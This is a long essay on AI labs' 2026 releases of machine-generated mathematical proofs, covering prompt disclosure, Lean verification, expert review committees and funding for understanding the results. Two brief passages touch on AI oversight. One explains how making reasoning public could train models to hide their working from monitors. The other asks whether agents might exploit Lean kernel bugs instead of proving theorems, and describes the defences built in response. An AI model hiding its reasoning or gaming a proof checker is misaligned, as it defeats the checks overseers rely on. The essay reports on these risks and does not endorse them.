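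The prompts matter because a person can put much of the solution into the question. "Decide whether this conjecture is true" leaves the model more to do than "find a counterexample using this construction". OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes process in some detail, so readers know that the agents had the solution to a related problem to start from. For most of the October results, the company said only that they came from one prompt to one agent. If those prompts were as short and general as the first example, the achievement was remarkable, but readers cannot check without seeing them.

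OpenAI gave no reason for publishing only ten of the prompts from its October release, and trade secrecy would be a weak one. If OpenAI used much the same generic prompt for most of the problems, it could publish the template once and reveal very little. Alpöge solved five of the August problems with a public model and a generic prompt, so that approach involves no obvious secret. If the prompts instead contained elaborate instructions or mathematical hints, they might be commercially valuable, but readers would then need them even more to judge what the model had contributed.

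The case for keeping the reasoning private is stronger. Competitors can train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation, and detailed reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answer. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, an earlier model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the main reason was to protect the reasoning from "supervision pressure", and preventing distillation was secondary.

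Developers can check whether a model is behaving badly by reading its reasoning, but only if what it writes reflects how it is working through the problem. If the reasoning were public, the lab would be tempted to train the model to keep it polite, tidy and inoffensive, and the model might learn to leave out what the developers need to see. For a model with dangerous abilities, the harm from this could far outweigh the benefit of a better explanation of an algebra proof.

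But Pachocki was explaining the design of a product, not the October release. The advisory group did not ask for raw reasoning and would accept a summary, which the lab can produce afterwards without changing how the model thinks. A summary also gives competitors less to copy than raw reasoning would, and they can already train on 722 finished manuscripts. OpenAI published ten summaries, so it evidently considered some safe to release. It may have needed more time to check the others for sensitive details, but it didn't say so.

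The time and cost of each result may be more sensitive, because competitors could use them to infer how efficiently the unreleased model runs. But OpenAI had already given an average for the whole collection and reported the number of agents and hours for the Navier–Stokes proof. The average is also a poor guide to the exceptions. The zeta-function theorem did not come from the standard procedure, so a university that budgeted three hours for a similar problem would probably need more time. OpenAI could at least have reported separately on the results that took far more effort than the rest.

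### What should come with a Lean file

The group wants labs to formalise their proofs as far as possible. A Lean proof saves experts from searching for errors in an argument that may turn out to be worthless. The recommendations also cover the files that accompany the proof, because readers need to know exactly which theorem the computer checked.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how this worked for OpenAI's August release. An index file called formalization.yaml lists the twelve main results, with the name of each formal theorem, the file that contains it and the axioms (basic assumptions) on which it depends. Anyone who wants to check that the formal statements match the mathematics can read twelve statements and skip the 249 pages of manuscript. The release also had challenge files for Comparator, an independent proof checker. A challenge file states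 the theorem and puts "sorry" where the proof should be, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof fills the gap for exactly that statement. With this setup, a lab can't quietly prove an easier theorem than the one it announced.

The August index listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed the work and human peer review had not begun. The label is short and fairly unflattering, but it gives readers the information they need about how the work was reviewed.

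Xena found that the connection between the papers and the formal proofs was less clear in October. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The group allows a lab to publish an unformalised proof if formalisation would cause an unacceptable delay, but the lab must clearly state the paper's status, for example that it has formalised everything except some standard results that mathematicians already accept. OpenAI's general warning that unformalised results could contain errors was honest, but it was not much help to readers of the paper on Lech's conjecture, where the main theorem in the Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A sentence at the top of the manuscript saying which results had been formalised would have been enough.

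If OpenAI had waited until it had formalised everything, it would almost certainly have found the sign error behind the three withdrawals, since none of those papers had a Lean proof. But more than half the collection would have stayed private for longer, including many papers that may be sound. Avoiding that delay seems worth three withdrawals, provided that readers know which checks each paper has had. The mathematicians at the Harvard summit also saw formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, and they wanted experts in each subject to guide how the formal libraries are built.

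### Should a lab publish its failures?

The group wants the lab to explain how AI came to be used on each problem it solved. In the Navier–Stokes case, for example, readers needed to know about the rumour that prompted the work to judge the dispute over credit fairly. OpenAI gave no such background in its October announcement.

When a lab releases many results together, the group also wants a separate document that refers to all of them, explains how the lab chose the problems and gives the number of failures on problems "of comparable difficulty". A total alone would not meet this last condition. Suppose 400 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems were famous and the model solved 372 problems in all. If 20 of those it solved were famous, its success rate would be 5% on the famous problems and about 10% on the others. If 200 were famous, the rates would be 50% and just under 5%. The second result would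 be far more impressive, but the total would be the same.

The group did not ask for the names of the unsolved problems, although many researchers would like to have them. A full list could harm the lab by showing competitors the model's weaknesses and giving them problems to target, and the first competitor to solve one could boast about it. OpenAI has not publicly given these or any other reasons for withholding the list.

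Labs can survive having their failures made public. Outsiders chose the First Proof problems in February, so everyone could see which ones OpenAI's model had missed, and the company still published its ambitious results in August. A list of more than 3,000 failures would attract more attention, but it would also make the successes easier to believe.

Publication might also harm mathematicians. A student whose thesis problem appeared on the list might find several labs working on it a week later. Another might conclude from a three-hour failure that AI couldn't solve their problem, when a longer attempt or the next model would. Publishing only the totals for each field and rough level of difficulty would avoid most of this harm and still give the group what it asked for. OpenAI would have to sort the problems first, but its models could do much of that work.

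### One large batch or a slow trickle?

AHM condemned the scale of the October release as "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and wrote that they "did not ask for this work to be done". Many people on social media mocked that statement. Aaronson joined in, imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities. He pointed out that AHM's members speak for themselves, not for the mathematical community. But he wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to keep pressing AI companies to behave better.

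AHM had a point about attention, because few people can read a deep new paper in a given specialty, and a large batch divides their attention. The famous results are likely to get most of it. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, wrote that he had thought of the zeta-function result as "complete science fiction". A modest result in a quiet field will not provoke that reaction, and it may be years before anyone reads it carefully.

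Releasing the papers slowly would do little to solve this. At one result family a week, OpenAI would have taken just over seven years to publish the October collection, and even at one a day, more than a year. Meanwhile, mathematicians would have been working on problems that the model had already solved. Aaronson expected that if the relevant experts understood the ideas in all 372 families, they would find many new uses for them, some of them practical. A slow schedule would delay those uses. It would also give the lab a new headline every week, which fits poorly with the group's request not to treat theorems as marketing.

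The advisory group asked for results as soon as possible, but it did not object to large batches and made specific provision for a lab that releases many results at once. OpenAI did not explain why it chose a single batch, though it said in September that it wanted to help the field prepare, which is a reason to tell everyone at the same time.

When a lab has a collection of papers that depend on one another, it can publish them all at once with a map of which papers depend on which, so that experts know where to start checking. This provides most of the benefit behind the better argument for a slower release, which is that experts could look for mistakes in the results that others rely on before the lab published hundreds of pages of consequences.

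## How do experts check and understand results written by a model?

Once a lab has put proofs online with Lean files, anyone with a good enough computer can start checking them, and checking that they are internally consistent doesn't require understanding them. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and doing this check, "not that I understood any of them".

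A mathematician who wants to build on a result has to know that the formal statement matches the original problem, that the proof is correct, and why the proof works. Lean can check whether the proof is correct. Experts have to judge whether the statement matches the problem and work out why the theorem holds. Working out why it holds usually takes much longer.

### What Lean can't tell you about a statement

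The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can personally verify every result, which is partly why Lean appeals to mathematicians. A theorem in Lean has a statement, which defines what someone wants to prove, and a proof, which derives the statement from axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof, but it cannot compare the statement with a sentence in English.

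Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in his November post on Lean for Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in Lean in the obvious way, and the code compiles, which means Lean accepts it as well-formed. But Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the Lean statement is false.

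This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could produce a valid proof of a false statement. Making a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then compiles and looks like a success. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version of the Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force on the fluid only if the force is smooth. In a Mastodon post on 8 September, the Fields Medal winner Terence Tao (2026) noted that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already made similar equations break down with a rougher force. Someone who left just the word "smooth" out of the formal statement could therefore get a valid proof of a result much closer to what people already knew.

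An expert can usually catch such a slip quickly if Mathlib, the shared Lean library, already contains the definitions. In some subjects, someone has to write them first. When Buzzard was writing, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

Buzzard also discusses a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that a reader would need to check. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

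That is reasonable up to a point. If Axiom's system had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and a proof impossible. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem might still be true and provable.

### Checking that the proof is really a proof

Buzzard also recommends asking whether Lean code from an AI compiles, whether it proves the theorem it appears to prove, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

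Compiling a formal proof can take more memory than an expert's computer has. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

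Code that compiles may still prove the wrong thing, for example by changing a key definition so that the statement becomes trivial. Comparator guards against this by checking the theorem against a separate challenge file, and OpenAI's October repository includes such files.

Bugs in Lean became more worrying in 2026. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding weaknesses in software, including Lean's own kernel. He published two reports on such bugs in August. Some people wondered whether an agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to.

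Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, and a single command now rechecks a proof with all of them. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. A compiler fault could still introduce errors into the program, so Breitner also had it translated into another programming language, Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault. A false proof would now have to get past several programs written by different people in different languages.

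### A correct theorem beside an unchecked argument

A paper's Lean file may also contain a different proof from the paper itself. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a study of this problem, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen. They found that the Lean proof OpenAI published for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the written one. They argue that when an AI translates an argument into Lean, a successful check may provide no evidence about the argument in the paper.

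This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. But a mathematician who reads the paper to learn the method can't assume that Lean has checked every step in it. If she gets stuck at step 40, she may be misunderstanding a correct step, or the step may be wrong and the Lean proof may have taken another route.

The October manuscripts can be hard to read even without this problem. By 26 October, OpenAI itself was describing its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Tao had a better experience with the related fluid proofs by Alpöge and Buckmaster. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to him by phone, which Tao called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities".

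Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), published 13 days after the October release, reported that human experts had already worked through the zeta-function proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. But this was the collection's most celebrated result, and experts will take longer to get to most of the 372 families.

### The unit-distance result had nine readers first

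OpenAI had handled its first big result, in May, quite differently. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. More precisely, for any ε above 0, this number should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. A suitably scaled square grid has about this many pairs, and researchers long thought that no arrangement could have many more.

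To disprove the conjecture, the model had to show that for some fixed δ above 0, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs. According to Yellow's *OpenAI Model Cracks An 80-Year Math Problem No Human Could Solve*, the proof relied on algebraic number theory and passed external review. Algebraic number theory is a surprising tool for a problem about points in the plane, so a specialist in plane geometry might well have needed a number theorist's help to read the proof.

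Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* describes how OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper of remarks by nine mathematicians, who must have seen the argument before the public did. Other mathematicians could therefore ask nine named colleagues about it on the first day, whereas in October they had hundreds of manuscripts and often nobody to ask.

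About five weeks later, on 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete machine check of the counterexample. Using the company's new model, Sol, he had guided ChatGPT in writing a Lean proof that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The code was uneven in quality, but that matters little if people can learn the argument from the paper and mathematicians' comments on it.

This approach works well for one important theorem, but to find nine readers for each of the 372 families in October, OpenAI would have had to fill more than 3,300 places, often with the same few specialists.

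### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October, OpenAI tried something in between. It announced three new results and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the results. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each result.

The Chinese technology site DoNews reported the details. OpenAI immediately published the mathematics result, on how waves focus, because the experts it consulted advised it to. In computer science, the model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slow any method for solving certain logic puzzles must be. Hundreds of papers depend on it. OpenAI published that proof too, and asked Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to lead the work of verifying and explaining it. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had helped to propose the hypothesis, were now organising that work.

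The physics result went to a committee before the public could read it. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, but nobody had proved that the quantum version of the theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes proving this as a subproblem of a larger claim about the strong force and completions of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. Proving that the theory exists is also half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

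David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chaired the committee. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem, so the committee included an unusually good authority on what the problem required.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof agreed with the written account. They hoped to release the Lean proof the following week and promised a full day's notice before any release. By 25 November, 30 days after OpenAI's announcement, they had checked and reported on the first submission and accepted that it proved the existence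 of pure Yang–Mills theory.

In their statement that day, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first it was not, because the formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. This kind of gap is easy to leave because other quantum theories can satisfy the same general axioms, including very simple ones in which particles never interact. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

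The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. A Lean check can't detect this because it only tests whether the proof is valid.

The delay was controversial because other researchers could not examine the proof while the committee had it. Gross and the other members acknowledged good arguments on both sides. They thought the two shortcomings justified holding such material for a short, fixed period, so that it could be released with an account of what it did and did not establish. But they also thought that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and that physicists had not yet discussed it openly. So on 25 November, they released all of OpenAI's remaining material as they had received it, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of.

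The month was probably not wasted, but five very senior people spent it working on one part of one result.

### The Riemann hypothesis arrives without a paper

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He had found it with Claude, using an internal model. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a traditional paper in English, as Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

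The check took about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions, which he had posted only eight days before the announcement:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
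- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels accepted the proof, including con-leche and its Rust version.

The theorem's statement was easy to check because mathematicians had agreed on it long before the proof existed. No committee had to write stronger tests, as one did in the Yang–Mills case. Since there was no paper, there was also no written argument that could fail to match the code, but readers had almost nothing to learn from. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

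Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that. He wrote it with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two other estimates. It proves those two estimates from known theorems, but it reduces the upper bound to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

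The Lean code contains a full proof of the theorem. The guide explains how the last part of the argument fits together, but not why the 13 hypotheses hold. Readers will still have to find that out, and the proofs of those hypotheses probably contain most of the new ideas.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. At 50 lines to a page, that is roughly 1,500 pages, which a determined group could read. Another edition, meant for readers, is about four times as long because the shortest code is rarely the clearest.

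Alpöge can also help experts understand the proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that there was at least a human author to talk to. Torres cites a report that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated work, so Alpöge presumably knows much of the strategy. He may know less about the final stage, since he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

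On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a member of the advisory group, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo wrote without AI. One specialist had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people using AI models had reported problems in it. Mathematicians could read Masullo's argument, unlike the Lean proof, but they could rely only on the Lean proof.

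### Tao's case for digesting proofs

Tao was worried about this before any of the autumn's announcements. In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, quoted by McBurnett, he argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on generating proofs, especially on being first to solve a problem, and more on what he calls proof digestion. This includes exposition, refereeing, publication and finding the "right proof" of a result, which is often much simpler than the first one and shows more clearly where the theorem belongs.

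He argues that AI is making proofs abundant, while people still understand them slowly. When proofs were scarce, a new one was good evidence that somebody had understood something, so mathematicians could reward proofs as a stand-in for understanding. That no longer works if a machine can produce a proof without anyone understanding it.

Tao (2026) applied the argument to the Navier–Stokes problem on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution. Engineers and forecasters already have good methods for simulating fluids, and he did not expect a theorem about extreme cases to transform weather prediction. He therefore saw most of the problem's value in the ideas people would develop while solving it. He feared that a solution generated mainly by AI would "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances.

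The evidence that followed was mixed. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force, so OpenAI's proof had not stopped work on the problem. But they used AI heavily, and Tao described their paper as only "technically human-readable", although its general strategy was clear. The pair also announced a proof with Matei Coiculescu for frictionless fluids, which was in much better shape. Tao ranked it as the most digested of the day's three results.

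Understanding may not stay scarce. Rubinstein produced 265 pages of explanation in two days with public models, and future models may be much better teachers. Judging by Alpöge's 250,000 pages, though, models still need to improve at explaining the largest proofs, and people need time to absorb even a perfect explanation.

Philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Tao in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that the Lean code is not a proof, because a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. But "empty" may be too strong even if one accepts their definition. Many number theory papers prove results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding the 17 million lines of code.

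### Rewarding people who can explain

If understanding is scarce, mathematicians need a way to recognise it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", similar to the credit people used to get for proving an open problem. Grant Sanderson makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, so he has an obvious stake in exposition, but he also has a great deal of experience of it. The main difficulty is judging the work, because referees, who can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, will agree much less often on whether an explanation is compelling.

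STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a cruder test for 2027 by requiring every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The experimental rules also limit each author to five papers and make submissions public, with the authors' names on them. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

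A video is weak proof of understanding, because an author could read out a script that a model had written. But making one takes an honest author little effort, and someone who has to explain a paper in public, under their own name, has a good reason to learn what is in it. Asking for a video has not kept the number of submissions down. The two previous editions drew about 800, and in November the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

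The Clay Mathematics Institute must decide whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis earns a $1 million prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute accepts that the proof has been "found and formally verified". But the prize rules are based on both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute expects the route from the announcement to rigorous human understanding to be arduous, and it is in no hurry to evaluate the proof.

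## What does the funding for expert understanding pay for, and who controls it?

Experts can take months to understand a new proof, and their universities normally pay for that time as part of a research job. No department had budgeted for 372 result families that arrived in one evening. In its October announcement, OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes about major AI results. Nine days later, it joined Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds mathematics and basic science, in a $15 million programme.

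### What the advisory group asked for

AGMAI had already called for such funding in September, when it asked labs to support the work of understanding their results, absorbing them into the field and looking for applications. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the October release "the beginning, not the completion".

The group suggested summer schools on complicated proofs and long-term research groups, according to *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A summer school works best once somebody can teach the proof. If nobody can, a long-term group is more useful because its members can divide up a 60-page proof and return to the parts where they get stuck.

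AGMAI wants "separate, already existing nonprofit institutions" with established procedures for awarding grants, rather than labs or AGMAI itself, to choose which activities get money. This would prevent labs from using the money to reward mathematicians who praise their work. It would also spare AGMAI a conflict of interest, because several members have posts at institutes that might apply. AGMAI's website lists the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge among Ulrike Tillmann's affiliations and the Simons Institute in Berkeley among Nikhil Srivastava's.

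The group bases the level of support a lab owes on the importance and complexity of what it releases, which determine how much work is left for others. A lab that publishes clearer papers therefore owes less, which gives it a financial reason to follow the group's advice on exposition.

### The Simons programme

On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced initiatives to help mathematicians "navigate the rapid rise of artificial intelligence". Researchers send proposals to the foundation, which oversees the awards (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*, 2026). The programme supports workshops, conferences and other activities in which researchers assess AI-assisted results, compare views on using AI and develop standards for reviewing such work. It also covers learning to use the new tools, according to 凤凰网.

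The funding can cover much more than explaining the October theorems. For example, a conference on how referees should treat AI-written papers would qualify, even though it wouldn't teach anyone the Unique Games proof. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide AI tools and computing to researchers with foundation support, who may include teams in other basic sciences.

The programme follows the advisory group's advice on who should decide. The foundation has funded mathematics for decades, since long before the dispute. Its president, David Spergel, said the mathematical community must lead the discussions about AI. Although the foundation helped pay for Lean's development and may therefore favour proposals that involve formal proof, it has no AI model to sell.

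It is less clear whether the $5 million is all of the funding OpenAI had promised or only the first part. The day after the announcement, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI still planned to say more about its workshops and programmes, but gave no date.

### How much of the $15 million is money?

News reports differ on whether Anthropic disclosed its contribution. EconoTimes wrote that the announcements gave a figure for OpenAI's contribution but not for Anthropic's or the foundation's. Almost four weeks later, 凤凰网 cited a post on X in which Anthropic commits $5 million. EconoTimes may have missed the post, because its account relies on the announcements from the foundation and OpenAI. Anthropic did state its share, so the foundation's can be calculated by subtracting the two companies' contributions from the total.

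| Partner | Share | What it consists of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 million | Money, with models and computing in addition |
| Anthropic | $5 million | A mixture of money, computing and access to Claude |
| Simons Foundation | $5 million, by subtraction | Presumably money |

On this reading, the programme has between $10 million and $15 million in cash, depending on how Anthropic divides its share between cash and Claude credits. The split matters because recipients can't spend credits on salaries or travel. Credits also probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, if it values them at the prices its customers pay.

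For some projects, though, researchers lack computing, as Buzzard found with the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A group trying to shorten such a proof, or translate it into a readable form, might need far more computing than it could afford but only a modest travel budget.

### The call for Math+AI institutes

The Simons Foundation published its call for applications, *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), four days after announcing the programme. Applicants had six weeks to prepare a proposal before the deadline at noon on 1 December. That is quick for a grant of this kind but slow compared with the labs, as OpenAI announced three more major results in the first of those weeks.

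The Simons Foundation has long run a similar programme, *Targeted Grants to Institutes*, for established institutes in mathematics and theoretical physics that have a physical space. The grants are meant to strengthen contacts within the international scientific community. An institute can't use a grant to set itself up or as its main source of funding for running costs.

Three groups review full proposals for those older grants: the Simons Foundation's scientific staff, the scientific advisory board of its mathematics and physics division, and a committee of outside experts. The foundation also bars its employees, including those at its Flatiron Institute, from leading a project or receiving individual funding from one. AI companies have no formal role in this process. If the foundation handles the Math+AI applications the same way, OpenAI and Anthropic will have little direct influence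 over who gets a grant.

The older rules' requirement for a physical space would be a drawback if it carried over. An informal group like the one that checked the Riemann hypothesis code can do useful work within a day, but it may have no building or director. Under those rules, it would have to find an institute willing to apply on its behalf.

The foundation does not appear to have announced any awards by 5 December, only four days after the deadline. It labels the call a 2027 programme, so the grants will probably begin next year. By then, experts will have had months to study the most famous October results, so the grants could do more good for the lesser-known families, which may still be unopened.

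### Five months per result, at most

$15 million divided equally among the 372 result families is about $40,000 each. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, that would fund one for roughly five months.

The real figure will be lower. If only $10 million is cash, each family's share falls to about $27,000, which pays for just over three months of a researcher's time at $100,000 a year. A researcher can cost more than that once a university adds benefits and overheads. The foundation will also spend some of the money on standards, training and other labs' results. And the partners agreed on $15 million before the labs announced the Yang–Mills and Riemann results.

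The average family's share pays for five months of one expert's time, at a salary well below what a Nobel Prize winner usually earns. The five members of the Yang–Mills committee would have used up that share if they had worked full-time during their month of checking.

Alternatively, the foundation could spend $40,000 on a workshop. If travel and accommodation cost $2,000 per person, 20 people could attend for a week. Together they would do 20 weeks of work, about the same as the single researcher, and a number theorist and a geometer could question each other directly. But their universities would still be paying 20 salaries that week, so the grant would cover only about half the real cost.

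Dividing the money equally would be strange anyway. The proof about the snake-shaped game probably doesn't need five months of work, while the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem may need much more. If the foundation put everything into 40 families, each would get $375,000, enough to pay a researcher for nearly four years, and the other 332 would get nothing. Funding papers unequally fits the advisory group's view that support should depend on importance and complexity. But someone has to read a paper fairly carefully to judge whether it deserves further study.

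Creating research jobs costs much more than running workshops. Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) describes a November initiative for early-career researchers that costs a little under $600,000 per position. At that rate, $15 million would create about 26 positions, and each person would have 14 result families to understand.

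OpenAI's $5 million share looks more generous next to its computing costs, since it exceeds even the upper end of the rough estimate for the whole October search. But computing costs are a poor guide to how much support is needed, because people have to read the results even when the search itself costs little.

### Who decides in other programmes?

Several other programmes help mathematicians to work with AI, though most aim to produce new results rather than explain existing ones.

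| Programme | What it provides | Main purpose | Who chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simons programme | Money, computing and model access | Assessing and understanding AI results | Simons Foundation |
| AI for Math Fund | Grants of $100,000 to $1 million | Better tools and data for AI in mathematics | Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Institute for Computer-Assisted Reasoning in Mathematics | A national institute at Carnegie Mellon University | Studying how AI and formal methods can change mathematical reasoning | The US National Science Foundation chose to fund it |
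| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Free ChatGPT for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians | Faster discovery | OpenAI |
| AI for Science | Free Claude credits | Ambitious research projects | Anthropic, with partner organisations |

The AI for Math Fund is the closest in size. It belongs to Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs funds for donors. UCLA reports that the fund has announced $18 million in grants. If all of that went to the first 29 projects, they received about $620,000 each on average. The 2026 round, described in Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, offers 12 to 24 months of support to individuals and teams anywhere in the world, so applicants don't need an institute or a building.

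The fund looks for work that would help the whole field but that no single university or company has a reason to do. Renaissance Philanthropy's examples include reliable open-source software and larger datasets for training models. In one project, Raghu Meka of UCLA and a colleague, Professor Kothari, are developing algorithms that search for proofs automatically. They plan to apply machine learning to Sidorenko's conjecture, a major open problem in combinatorics. If they succeed, mathematicians will have another proof to understand. The fund also wants to make AI tools easier for mathematicians to use, which could help them read proofs as well as produce them.

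Carnegie Mellon's institute receives public money. Insight Into Academia's *New AI-Focused Mathematics Institute Launches at Carnegie Mellon with NSF Backing* describes it as one of only six mathematics institutes supported by the National Science Foundation, and says the Simons Foundation also contributes. A government agency is more independent of the labs than any charity that takes their money. But the Simons Foundation now helps fund both the institute and the programme with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mathematician it turns down has fewer independent funders to approach.

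The labs' own programmes reach far more people. OpenAI offers 100,000 researchers free access to its best public ChatGPT models. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* lets 10,000 scientists start using Claude for free, and its AI for Science programme provides usage credits for months of sustained work. In late October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partners, including foundations and research groups.

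A mathematician can use any of these accounts to work through an October manuscript, as Rubinstein did with public models for the Riemann hypothesis. But the companies choose who qualifies and which models to provide, and they gain future customers. The Simons programme better meets the advisory group's standard because an outside body makes the awards.

### Does money answer the complaint that nobody asked?

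Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) puts AHM's complaint that nobody asked for the results directly below the headline, which presents the money as a response to bad publicity. That explanation is easy to believe because the programme came eight days after AHM's statement.

Funding doesn't resolve AHM's complaint. If a company imposes work on people, paying them afterwards makes the work less of a burden but doesn't mean they agreed to it. The results are public, however, so a student whose thesis problem has been solved will have to deal with that whether or not anyone funds a workshop, and she would have less help without the money.

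Mathematicians can want the labs' money without approving of how the results were produced. The advisory group, for example, asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, but in the same document asked them to fund the work of understanding the results if they went ahead.

OpenAI is supplying a third of the programme, so a mathematician who follows AHM's call to stop working with the company may not want a grant from the shared fund. The foundation could let applicants ask for money from its own share and decline the labs' tools.

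### Is it enough for the people doing the reading?

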